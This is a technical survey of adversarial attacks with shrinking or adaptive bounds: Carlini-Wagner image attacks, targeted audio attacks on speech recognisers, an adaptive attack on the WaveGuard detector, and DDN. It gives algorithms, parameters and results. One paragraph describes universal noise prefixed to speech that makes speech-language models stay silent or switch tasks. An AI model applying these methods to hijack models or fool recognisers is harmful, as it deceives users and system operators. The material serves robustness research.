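The ℓ2 attack uses the squared ℓ2 size in the weighted sum, along with the change of variable and the search for c. The attacker can also run it from several random points, drawn from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. On CIFAR-10, the attack's mean distortion for the easiest target was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

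Counting changed pixels gives no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack shrinks the set of pixels it may change in rounds. It starts with every pixel free to change and runs the ℓ2 attack. It then freezes the pixel that contributed least to the success, measured by the product of its change and its gradient, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. When the ℓ2 attack fails, the ℓ0 attack returns the last successful result. The code published with the paper (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) can freeze several pixels per round. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the attack changed 13 pixels on average, while an earlier method that starts with no pixels and adds them changed 58.

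Gradient descent on the ℓ∞ norm fails for another reason, which is that the norm's gradient acts only on the entry with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner illustrate this with one entry at 0.5 and another just below it. Nothing penalises an increase in the second entry, so the next step can raise it just above 0.5 while the first drops just below, which swaps their positions. For example, if at each step the loss term raises both entries by 0.01 and the size term lowers the larger one by 0.02, then (0.50, 0.49) becomes (0.49, 0.50) and then returns to (0.50, 0.49).

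The remedy is to penalise every entry above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

With τ = 0.45 in the same example, the size term lowers both entries by 0.02 and the loss term raises both by 0.01, so both fall together until they reach 0.45. The attack then lowers τ in rounds:

1. Set τ = 1 and c to a very small value. No valid image can break this threshold, so the first round looks for any adversarial example, whatever its size.
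2. Run gradient descent on the sum above, starting from the previous round's solution.
3. If the model does not give the target class, double c and repeat step 2. Give up when c passes a fixed maximum.
4. If every entry of δ is below τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and keep the last solution that met its threshold.

Each round starts from the previous solution (a warm start). This saves most of the computation, because the round has to reduce the largest changes by only about a tenth. Carlini and Wagner report that the warm start makes the ℓ∞ attack about as fast as the ℓ2 attack from a single starting point. The round that fails can take the most computation, since the search must try every remaining value of c before stopping. The ℓ∞ attack searches for c in the same way as Carlini's ℓ0 program, which starts c at 0.001 and doubles it up to 2 million, trying up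 to 31 values with 1,000 gradient steps for each.

### The formula and the programs

The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper has δᵢ − τ where it should have |δᵢ| − τ. As printed, it would let the attacker darken any pixel without penalty. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), a paper on adversarial training, prints the formula with the absolute value. *attack_cw.py* also computes it that way, as does Villalba's program (2020) in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*.

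If the largest change in a solution is already below τ, both programs first lower τ to that value, then multiply it by 0.9. They stop lowering τ at 1/256, about one grey level. Without the drop to that value, lowering τ from 1 to 1/256 takes 53 rounds.

Unlike a clip, the threshold can be exceeded, because an entry above τ only adds to the sum, and a large c can outweigh it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes the final perturbation as having every entry below τ. That follows from step 4, but *attack_cw.py* and Villalba's program both accept a round if the model errs, without comparing the largest change with τ, so the perturbation can exceed the threshold for that round.

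For a time, the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had a different method under the same name. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the "Carlini & Wagner ℓ∞ attack" takes a fixed ε from the user, uses the tanh function to keep every step within both the bound and the pixel limits, and minimises f alone. The manual describes the original attack as needing more computation and not certain to respect ε. The developers changed the code in Trusted-AI's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.9.0* to match the performance of the reference implementation, and the current documentation lists a shrink factor of 0.9. Distortions measured with the older method depend on the user's ε and are not comparable with those of the shrinking attack.

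### Results against the iterative sign method

For comparison, Carlini and Wagner turned the basic iterative method into a minimum-norm attack. They fixed its step size at 1/256, searched over ε and kept the smallest value that succeeded. Each test used 1,000 images. The mean ℓ∞ distortions, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Dataset | Target class | Shrinking threshold | Iterative sign method |
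|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | Any wrong class | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The shrinking attack always succeeded, as did the iterative sign method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the iterative sign method succeeded 99% of the time for random targets and 98% for the least likely class. The shrinking attack's advantage was small on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but large for targeted attacks on ImageNet, where the iterative sign method needed up to three times the distortion.

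On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, the older method produced 15% less distortion. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless claim in their introduction that their attacks cause less distortion than earlier ones in every case on undefended models. The tie on ImageNet is weak evidence about either method, because the smallest change an image file can store is 1/255, or 0.0039, and even the one-step method scored 0.004. They also write that they can get any desired label on ImageNet by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level, but their averages are about one and a half grey levels for a random target and two and a half for the least likely class.

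The shrinking attack was about ten times slower than the iterative sign method. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact times because only some of their implementations ran in parallel, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

### How precise a shrinking bound can be

Suppose that the inner search is perfect, so that it succeeds whenever a successful perturbation within the bound exists. Let ε* be the size of the smallest one. The attack tries the bounds τ₀, βτ₀, β²τ₀ and so on, where τ₀ is the starting bound and β the shrink factor. Let τ be the last bound at which it succeeds. Then τ ≥ ε*, and the next bound failed, so βτ < ε*. Together these give

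ε* ≤ τ < ε*/β.

The final bound exceeds ε* by a factor of less than 1/β, which is 1.11 for β = 0.9 and 1.25 for β = 0.8, the value Carlini and Wagner later used for speech. If ε* is equally likely to fall anywhere between two successive bounds on a logarithmic scale, the average excess is 5.5% for β = 0.9 and 12% for β = 0.8. Lowering τ to the largest change in the solution, as the two programs do, saves rounds without weakening the guarantee, because the same argument holds for the size of the last solution.

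In the two-input model the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation has size 0.3. Starting from τ = 1, a perfect search gives:

| Shrink factor | Last success | First failure | Excess over 0.3 | Bounds tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.262 | 9% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.282 | 5% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.8% | 121 |

The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − β), so ten times the precision costs about ten times the rounds.

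The coarseness of the factor 0.9 does not fully explain the CIFAR-10 result for the easiest target. The iterative sign method's distortion is an upper limit on ε*, so even with this factor, a perfect search would have had a mean distortion of at most 0.0078/0.9 = 0.0087, but the attack's mean was 0.0092. Either rounding to whole grey levels, which can add up to 0.002 to a change, or an inner search that sometimes failed too early could account for the rest.

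An early failed search leaves the final bound much further above the minimum than a coarse factor does. If the search in the two-input model missed the solution at τ = 0.590, the attack would stop with a bound of 0.656, more than twice the true minimum. Smaller steps give the search more chances to fail. Suppose each search that could succeed has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The attack then reaches its last possible success 74% of the time with a factor of 0.8, 54% with 0.9 and 0.2% with 0.99. In practice, small steps reduce the success rate less than this, because a warm start closer to the next solution makes each search easier. But a warm start also keeps the attack near the first solution it found, even if a smaller perturbation exists elsewhere.

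Doubling c after a failure guards against stopping only because c was too small. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* searched a grid of 8 values of c and 30 of τ for MNIST instead of shrinking τ in one direction, so a failure at one τ did not rule out success at a lower one. With up to 2,000 steps for each pair, this could take 480,000 steps per image, and the tests covered only 100 images.

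## Speech attacks that lower the bound after each success: from 2018

Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied the shrinking bound, previously used on images, to speech in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, which attacks DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. For any recording x and any phrase, they wanted to find a perturbation δ so small that x + δ sounds almost like x but DeepSpeech transcribes it as the chosen phrase. The best earlier targeted attack on speech recognisers could only produce transcriptions that sounded like the original. Untargeted attacks were easier but of little use to an attacker, since most of them only cause spelling mistakes.

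The attack is white-box. It computes gradients through the whole recogniser, from the output text back to the raw audio, and feeds the altered file to the recogniser directly instead of playing it through a loudspeaker.

### Loudness in decibels

A digital recording is a long list of samples. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 of them per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Carlini and Wagner measure the level of a signal by its largest sample, on a logarithmic scale:

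dB(x) = maxᵢ 20 · log₁₀|xᵢ|.

The distortion is the level of the perturbation minus the level of the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x) = 20 · log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞).

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 1,000, the distortion is −20 dB. Halving the perturbation lowers the distortion by 6 dB, so more negative numbers mean quieter perturbations. Because ‖x‖∞ is constant for a given recording, a bound in decibels is equivalent to an ℓ∞ bound, and clipping can enforce it. For this recording, a bound of −31 dB lets every sample change by up to 282.

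The measure compares only the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording. If a slammed door sets the recording's peak, a bound of −31 dB still allows changes of 282 in the pauses between words, where nothing masks them. Averaging in decibels corresponds to taking a geometric mean of the ratios, which gives very loud perturbations less weight than an ordinary mean would.

### Scoring a transcription

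An image classifier gives one score per class, but a speech recogniser can output an enormous number of phrases. DeepSpeech divides the sound into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a blank symbol. It turns a sequence with one symbol per frame into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. For example, the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

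Many sequences give the same phrase. The probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all its sequences, and the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. Suppose there are two frames, and each gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three sequences produce the text "a":

- a, a: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- a, blank: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- blank, a: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

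The probabilities of the sequences that spell "a" add up to 0.64, so the CTC loss for "a" is 0.45. The empty text has a probability of only 0.36, but the most probable single sequence is blank, blank. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame, so it outputs nothing. Beam search follows several sequences at once and combines those that spell the same phrase, so it can find "a". Recognisers use either method, and an attack that works against one may fail against the other.

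### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner would have liked to minimise the distortion directly, but a descent on the ℓ∞ norm oscillates, as they had found with images. They put the ℓ∞ norm into a bound and minimise the ℓ2 size instead:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ,

where t is the target phrase and c again weights the loss. The altered recording must also stay within the range of values a file can store. The attack then runs as follows:

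1. Start with a large τ.
2. Run gradient descent until DeepSpeech outputs exactly t. A single wrong letter counts as a failure.
3. Lower τ and resume the descent from the current δ.
4. Stop when the descent finds no solution at the new bound, and return the last success.

τ is a hard limit here, unlike the threshold in their 2016 image attack. The ℓ2 term is there to keep the perturbation small in samples well inside the bound.

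The CTC loss reaches zero only when the recogniser gives the target phrase a probability of 1, but the recogniser outputs the phrase long before that. The loss term keeps raising the probability after the attack has succeeded, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 100 test recordings of Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten wrong transcriptions chosen at random for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB, where the perturbation's peak is about a sixth of the recording's, to −45 dB, where it is less than a hundredth. Each extra character in the target phrase raised the distortion by about 0.1 dB, but a longer original recording made the attack easier, which roughly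 cancelled out the effect of a longer phrase. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when the card processed ten at once.

### A better loss, and harder targets

To avoid pushing on letters that the recogniser already gets "right", Carlini and Wagner replaced the CTC loss with a margin for each frame:

max(highest score of any other symbol − score of the target symbol, 0).

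Their paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward the attacker for moving away from the target. The loss requires a specified symbol for each frame, so they first ran the CTC attack, recorded the sequence of symbols it produced, and started a second attack from that solution with the sequence fixed. They also gave each frame its own weight c, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single weight has to be large enough for the hardest.

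| Attack | Mean distortion | Perturbation's peak relative to the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| CTC loss | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| Margin loss, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| Text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| Starting from classical music | −20 dB | 1/10 |

The 7 dB gain depends on greedy decoding, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame, so the fixed sequence only has to be the most likely one frame by frame. Beam search can choose a different phrase. When Carlini and Wagner tried it, the output often came closer to the target but did not match it, so the −38 dB figure can't be fairly compared with the −31 dB one.

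DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second, one per frame. At that rate only one sequence spells the target, so the position of each letter is fixed. The attacks on music used five-second clips and 20,000 gradient steps instead of at most 5,000. Carlini and Wagner could also hide speech by making DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as silence.

### The released program

The paper gives neither the starting bound nor the shrink factor. Both are in the program that Carlini published as *Audio Adversarial Examples*, although its instructions warn that it is a later version and not the code behind the paper's results. It works on the scale of the samples, with these default settings:

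- The bound starts at 2,000.
- The program takes 1,000 gradient steps and checks every tenth step whether DeepSpeech outputs the target phrase. A comment in the code still says every hundredth.
- After a success it saves the altered recording and lowers the bound in the same way as the programs for the 2016 image attack, but multiplies by 0.8 instead of 0.9.

In decibels, each multiplication lowers the bound by

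20 · log₁₀(1/0.8) = 1.94 dB.

For a recording that peaks at 10,000, the starting bound is −14 dB. Nine successes lower the bound to 268, or −31.4 dB, which is 1.94 dB per success. If the search is perfect, the last successful bound is therefore less than 1.94 dB above the smallest possible one. This gap is small compared with the 30 dB spread between recordings and the 7 dB gained from a better loss, so a shrink factor closer to 1 would have improved the results much less than the better loss did.

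The program differs from the paper's description in two ways. After a failure, it keeps searching at the same bound until the 1,000 steps run out instead of stopping, so an attack that fails at one check can succeed at the next. If the attack never succeeds, the program still saves its last attempt and prints the same "Worked" message, so users have to run the recogniser on the result to check it, as the instructions advise.

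### Scaling the perturbation in place of the bound

An attack can multiply the clipped perturbation by a shrinking factor instead of lowering the clipping bound. The order of operations then matters, as the pseudocode in *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) illustrates. *WaveGuard* proposes detecting attacks by transcribing each recording twice, once unchanged and once after a transformation g, such as filtering or reducing the sampling rate, and flagging the recording if the two texts differ a lot. The detector was right at least 95% of the time with every transformation against targeted attacks that ignored the defence.

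Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own defence. The attacker now needs both x + δ and g(x + δ) to give the target phrase, so the loss is the sum of two CTC losses. The loop has a scale r, which starts at 1, and repeats three lines:

1. δ ← δ − α · sign(gradient)
2. δ ← r · clip(δ, −ε, ε)
3. If both transcriptions match the target, save δ and set r ← 0.8r.

The second line stores the scaled value in δ. The next step starts from that value and scales it again, so the perturbation shrinks at every step, not just after a success.

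Consider one sample whose gradient always has the same sign, so that the attack wants to push it as far as possible. At a fixed r its size s changes at each step to

s ← r · min(s + α, ε).

If the clip has no effect, s stops changing when s = r(s + α), which gives s = rα/(1 − r). If the clip does have an effect, s settles at rε. The smaller of these two values applies, so for r = 0.8 the sample settles at the smaller of 4α and 0.8ε.

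The experiments used α = 10 and, at first, ε = 500. With these values the size falls far below the intended bound:

| Successes so far | r | Intended bound, rε | Where the sample settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 320 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 256 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 205 | 6.9 |

A sample perturbed by 500 when the attack first succeeds goes to 400, 328, 270 and 224 in the next four steps. The loop removes more than half of the perturbation before the attacker has much chance to adjust it. If a recording needs changes of 300, the loop as printed can pass through that size but cannot stay there and search.

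The attacker can remove the fault either by clipping to rε or by keeping the unscaled δ in memory and applying r only when adding the perturbation to the recording. Carlini's released loop keeps the scale in a separate variable and never writes a rescaled value back into δ, so the scaling cannot build up.

It is unclear whether Hussain and colleagues ran the loop as printed. Their code repository, *WaveGuard Defense* (shehzeen, 2020), has instructions for the defences and the detector, refers users to existing programs for the attacks, and does not mention the adaptive attack. The published distortions can't resolve the question, because the loop returns the last successful perturbation and not the size at which δ settles. If they ran it as printed, the attack was weaker than it should have been and the defence looks stronger than it is.

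With that reservation, the results on 100 Common Voice recordings were:

| Transformation | Starting bound | Mean final size | Mean distortion | Both transcriptions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 72% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 81% |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 78% |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% |
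| Mel spectrogram | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 31% |
| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 73% |

Every attack succeeded against the recogniser when no transformation was used. The last two methods rebuild the sound from a compact description of either the energy at each pitch (the mel spectrogram) or the speaker's vocal tract (linear predictive coding). A perturbation survives only if it changes that description, which requires it to be loud.

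The mel spectrogram rows also show that an attack that can only lower its bound can't correct a starting bound that is too small. With starting bounds of 500 and 1,000, the attack never succeeded, so the final size is the starting value. Hussain and colleagues had to choose a larger starting bound by hand, whereas later attacks raise the bound automatically after a failure.

### A bound taken from human hearing

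A quiet perturbation can still be easy to hear if it is spread evenly over the recording. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues kept the shrinking bound for the first stage of their attack on Lingvo, a speech recogniser from Google. In the second stage, they replaced the bound with a model of what people can hear.

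The first stage takes 1,000 sign steps of size 100 and clips after each one. It sets the bound as Carlini's program does. The bound starts at 2,000, and the attack checks for success every ten steps. After a success, it lowers the bound to the largest change in any sample, if that is smaller, and then multiplies the bound by 0.8. The step size stays at 100, but after 14 successes the bound is at most 88, so a single step can move a sample from zero to the bound. This makes the search coarse when the perturbation is quietest.

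The second stage drops the bound on amplitude and uses frequency masking. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, and more so at frequencies above it than below. Qin and colleagues compute how loud a sound at each frequency can be before people hear it:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, and compute the power at each frequency.
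2. Find the maskers. These are local peaks that are loud enough to hear in a quiet room and that are the strongest sound in their neighbourhood.
3. For each masker, compute the level below which it hides other sounds. This threshold falls off on both sides.
4. Add up the power of these thresholds and of the threshold in quiet. The result is a global threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.

Under the formulas, a tone of 80 dB at about 1,250 Hz hides sounds of up to 71 dB at its own frequency, up to 59 dB at about 1,460 Hz and up to 44 dB at about 1,080 Hz. These levels are on a scale that sets the loudest frequency in each window to 96 dB, and are not relative to the recording's peak sample.

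The attack then minimises

loss of the recogniser + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the perturbation's power at frequency k, in decibels. Power below the threshold costs nothing. The second term has the same form as the one in the 2016 image attack, but with a threshold that varies with frequency and time instead of a single τ. Here α is a weight, not a step size. It starts at 0.05. The attack multiplies it by 1.2 if a check every 20 steps finds a success and by 0.8 if a check every 50 steps finds a failure. Over 100 steps of steady success the weight grows by a factor of 2.5, and over 100 steps of steady failure it falls by about a third.

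Qin and colleagues needed the first stage because the second failed on its own. Pushing a large perturbation under the hearing threshold while also fooling the recogniser proved too hard. Shrinking the bound in the first stage produced a small perturbation that was already close to doing both, which gave the second stage a good starting point.

All 1,000 attacks succeeded, each turning one sentence from an audiobook into another of similar length. Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online to listen to recordings through headphones, and compared their attack with the one from 2018:

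| Listeners' answers | Clean recording | 2018 attack | Hearing-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the clean recording as more natural | – | 82% | 66% |
| Judged it identical to the clean recording | 85% | 24% | 76% |

In the middle row, 50% would mean that people could not tell the difference. So people who hear only the altered recording are unlikely to notice anything, but they still do better than chance when they can compare it with the original.

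The hidden perturbations were easy to disrupt: when Hussain and colleagues applied their transformations to four kinds of attack, they recovered the original transcription most often from this attack.

### Raising the bound to survive a room

The 2018 attack and the hearing-based attack both had a success rate of 0% when Qin and colleagues passed the altered recordings through a simulated room, which adds echoes. A third version of the attack therefore simulates a randomly chosen room at each step and optimises the perturbation to work with echoes also.

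The attack again starts with a bound of 2,000 and lowers it when the speech recognizer outputs the target phrase in one room. After 2,000 steps, it raises the bound it has reached by 300 or 400 and holds it there for another 4,000 steps, now requiring success in ten random rooms. This single increase is meant to make the perturbation more robust and is not a response to a failure.

In tests on 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms, the attack succeeded 63.0% of the time with the margin of 300 and 64.6% with 400. Listeners heard noise in all of these recordings, compared with 6% of the clean ones. Adding the hearing model to the attack with the margin of 300 lowered its success rate to 49.7%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of the recordings. For 19% of the robust perturbations, the refined version never succeeded in eight training rooms at once. Qin and colleagues did not achieve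 an attack that works through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

### Shorter perturbations and reusable ones

Later work on speech has mostly changed where the perturbation goes. *FAAG* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) altered only the opening of a recording. It estimated how long the opening had to be from the number of characters in the target phrase and the speaker's speaking rate, and ran the 2018 attack on that part alone, with the same factor of 0.8 and a check every 100 steps. This cut the attack time by around 60%. The average success rate was above 85%, measured as the share of correct characters rather than exact matches. The recogniser got 94.7% of the characters right when two spaces were added after the target phrase to make a clear break, compared with 81.2% with one space.

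Their printed pseudocode multiplies a bound in relative decibels by 0.8, which would raise a bound of −20 dB to −16 dB and allow a louder perturbation. To shrink the bound, the factor has to multiply the amplitude. Their reported levels, from 31 to 43 dB, are positive, so they cannot be distortions relative to the recording and cannot be compared with the −31 dB from 2018.

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording, but a universal attack reuses a single perturbation, so an attacker can apply it to live speech without further computation. Hussain and colleagues reran such an attack with a fixed bound of 400, and it garbled more than half of the transcription on 81% of the recordings. For their recordings, that bound is about −31 dB, as loud as the average targeted attack of 2018.

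Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, attack language models that accept speech by putting the same short piece of noise before any recording. The noise can make the model give no answer or do a different task from the one the user asked for. They optimise only the probability of the wanted output, with no term for loudness, and vary the length of the noise between experiments. On Qwen2-Audio, 0.64 seconds of noise never silenced the output, while 3.2 seconds always did. On Granite-Speech, 3.2 seconds silenced 98.5% of the outputs under greedy decoding but 46.0% under beam search. Success also depended on the decoder for DeepSpeech, but Ma and colleagues attribute the difference here to a default setting that favours long outputs.

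Some attacks on speaker recognition systems, which identify who is talking, also hide the perturbation under louder sound. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026) describes an attack that alters only the high-energy parts of speech. It reports a success rate 20% higher than conventional methods, with scores above 3.5 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5.

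These attacks differ in what they do with the bound and in what a success costs:

| Attack | Bound | Success rate | Cost in audibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Shrinks | 100% | −31 dB on average |
| Qin and colleagues, hearing model | Shrinks, then gives way to a hearing threshold | 100% | Noise heard in 23% of recordings, 19% if clean |
| Qin and colleagues, simulated rooms | Shrinks, then rises once and stays fixed | 63–65% | Noise heard in all recordings |
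| Hussain and colleagues, against the mel spectrogram | Shrinks from 4,000 | 31% | −15 dB on average |
| Miao and colleagues | Shrinks, on the opening only | Over 85% of characters | No comparable figure |
| Universal noise, as Hussain and colleagues ran it | Fixed at 400 | 81%, untargeted | About −31 dB |
| Ma and colleagues, on Qwen2-Audio | None in the objective; fixed length | 100%, greedy decoding | 3.2 seconds of noise before the speech |

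## Bounds that move up and down: DDN and FMN, 2018 to 2021

Some of the speech attacks on the mel spectrogram never succeeded, because their bound started too low and could only fall. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), a 2018 image attack by Rony and colleagues that measures perturbations in ℓ2, already avoided this problem. After each gradient step, it checks whether the model errs, then lowers the bound by 5% if it does and raises it by 5% if it doesn't. A failure therefore uses only one step, and the search continues.

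Rony and colleagues wanted to remove the weight c, which balances loss against perturbation size in the Carlini-Wagner attack. They ran that attack on MNIST with nine search steps per image and recorded the best weight for each. The best weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed larger weights than ordinary ones. No single weight suited every image, and searching for each one was too slow for adversarial training. DDN drops both the size term and the weight. It uses the gradient only to set the perturbation's direction and uses the bound to set its length.

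### The DDN algorithm

The attack starts with δ = 0 and a bound of ε = 1, and repeats these lines K times:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image. For a targeted attack, use the target class and flip the sign.
2. Rescale the gradient to length α and add it to δ.
3. If the model errs on the current image, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Make the new image x + ε · δ/‖δ‖₂, so that the perturbation has length exactly ε.
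5. Clip the pixels to the interval from 0 to 1 and round them to 256 levels.

Line 2 rescales the gradient because the cross-entropy of a confident model starts near zero and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack. Without rescaling, any fixed learning rate would be too small at first and too large later. The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve. Line 3 reuses the model's output from line 1, so each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The attack returns the successful image closest to x.

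The text and the printed pseudocode disagree on where each step starts. In the text, each step starts from the rescaled point, but in the pseudocode δ keeps its unscaled length, so the steps add up. Fifty steps in roughly the same direction would give δ a length of about 41, and the next step, of length 0.5, could turn it by less than one degree. The same step could turn a perturbation of length 0.4 by about 50 degrees. The version in the text can therefore keep correcting the direction of δ for much longer.

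The value of γ follows from the smallest change an image file can store, one colour value of one pixel moved by one grey level, which has size 1/255. Since DDN rounds, it reaches this change from any bound below 1.5/255, or 3/510. The bound must be able to fall that far in K steps:

ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 3/510, so γ > 1 − (3/(510 ε₀))^(1/K).

With ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0501, and Rony and colleagues use γ = 0.05. For 1,000 steps the formula would allow a γ of about 0.005, but they kept 0.05 throughout.

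### Why the bound keeps falling while it oscillates

In the two-input model, L = 1.2 − 3δ₁ − δ₂, the gradient always has the same direction, so DDN has the best ℓ2 direction from its first step and only needs to find the length. The model misclassifies the input when ε exceeds 0.3795.

| Step | Bound ε | Does the model err? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9975 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.3962 | Yes |
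| 21 | 0.3764 | No |
| 22 | 0.3952 | Yes |
| 23 | 0.3755 | No |
| 54 | 0.3797 | Yes |
| 55 | 0.3607 | No |
| 56 | 0.3788 | No |
| 57 | 0.3977 | Yes |

The bound rises once, because the original image is not adversarial, and then falls by 5% per step until it passes the boundary at step 21. From there it alternates between a raise and a cut. The two do not cancel:

(1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ² = 0.9975.

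Each pair of steps lowers the bound by 0.25%, so the successful sizes fall from 0.3962 to 0.3797. At step 56, one raise is no longer enough to make the model err, and a second raise takes the bound to 0.3977. The sizes then fall again, but only to 0.3802, so 0.3797 remains the best result after 100 steps.

A cut followed by a raise multiplies the bound by 1 − γ², so the bound ends slightly lower each time instead of alternating between the same two values forever. The last successful bound in a descent is therefore less than 1/(1 − γ²) times the true distance d, which is an error of at most about 0.25% for γ = 0.05. A bound that only shrinks by 5% at a time can end up to 5.3% too high, and in this example it would stop at 0.3962. The finer search takes up to about 2/γ steps after the first failure, or 40 here. A smaller γ would give a closer answer but take more steps.

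In a deep network, DDN also has to find the direction while the bound moves. Each gradient step turns δ a little, and the rescaling removes any change in length. The gradient and δ point the same way where the sphere of radius ε just touches the decision boundary, so further steps there no longer turn δ. The attack then behaves as it does in the example.

In *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021), Liu and Cao argued that a fixed γ needlessly slows the approach to the boundary. Their attack checks whether the model misclassified the images from the last two steps. If the model erred on both or neither, the bound has not crossed the boundary, and γ grows. If it erred on only one, γ shrinks. On 1,000 images per dataset, 70 steps of this attack gave slightly smaller mean perturbations than 100 steps of DDN: 1.446 against 1.447 on MNIST,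 0.1669 against 0.1676 on CIFAR-10 and 0.472 against 0.477 on ImageNet. With 1,000 steps the difference nearly vanished. Liu and Cao chose different starting values of γ for the three datasets, from 0.1 to 0.4, whereas DDN used the same settings for all of them, so part of the reduction in steps may come from tuning.

### DDN against the Carlini-Wagner attack

Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset on one graphics card. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, with early stopping.

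| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Gradients per image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.424 | 1,000 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 |
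| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

On ImageNet, DDN took ten minutes, compared with 35 hours for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its perturbations were 18% smaller. On MNIST, its distortion was within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's. The Carlini-Wagner attack is much weaker when limited to 100 steps, even though Rony and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight for each dataset. Against the hardest target class on MNIST, the 100-step version succeeded on 32% to 70% of the images, depending on how it divided the steps, while DDN succeeded on all of them.

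For targeted attacks on ImageNet, the comparison uses the distortions that Carlini and Wagner published. Over random target classes, DDN's mean distortion was 1.026 after 100 steps, slightly worse than Carlini and Wagner's 0.96, and 0.844 after 1,000 steps. For the hardest target class, DDN did better at 100 steps, with 1.71 against 2.22, but it failed on 0.5% of the images.

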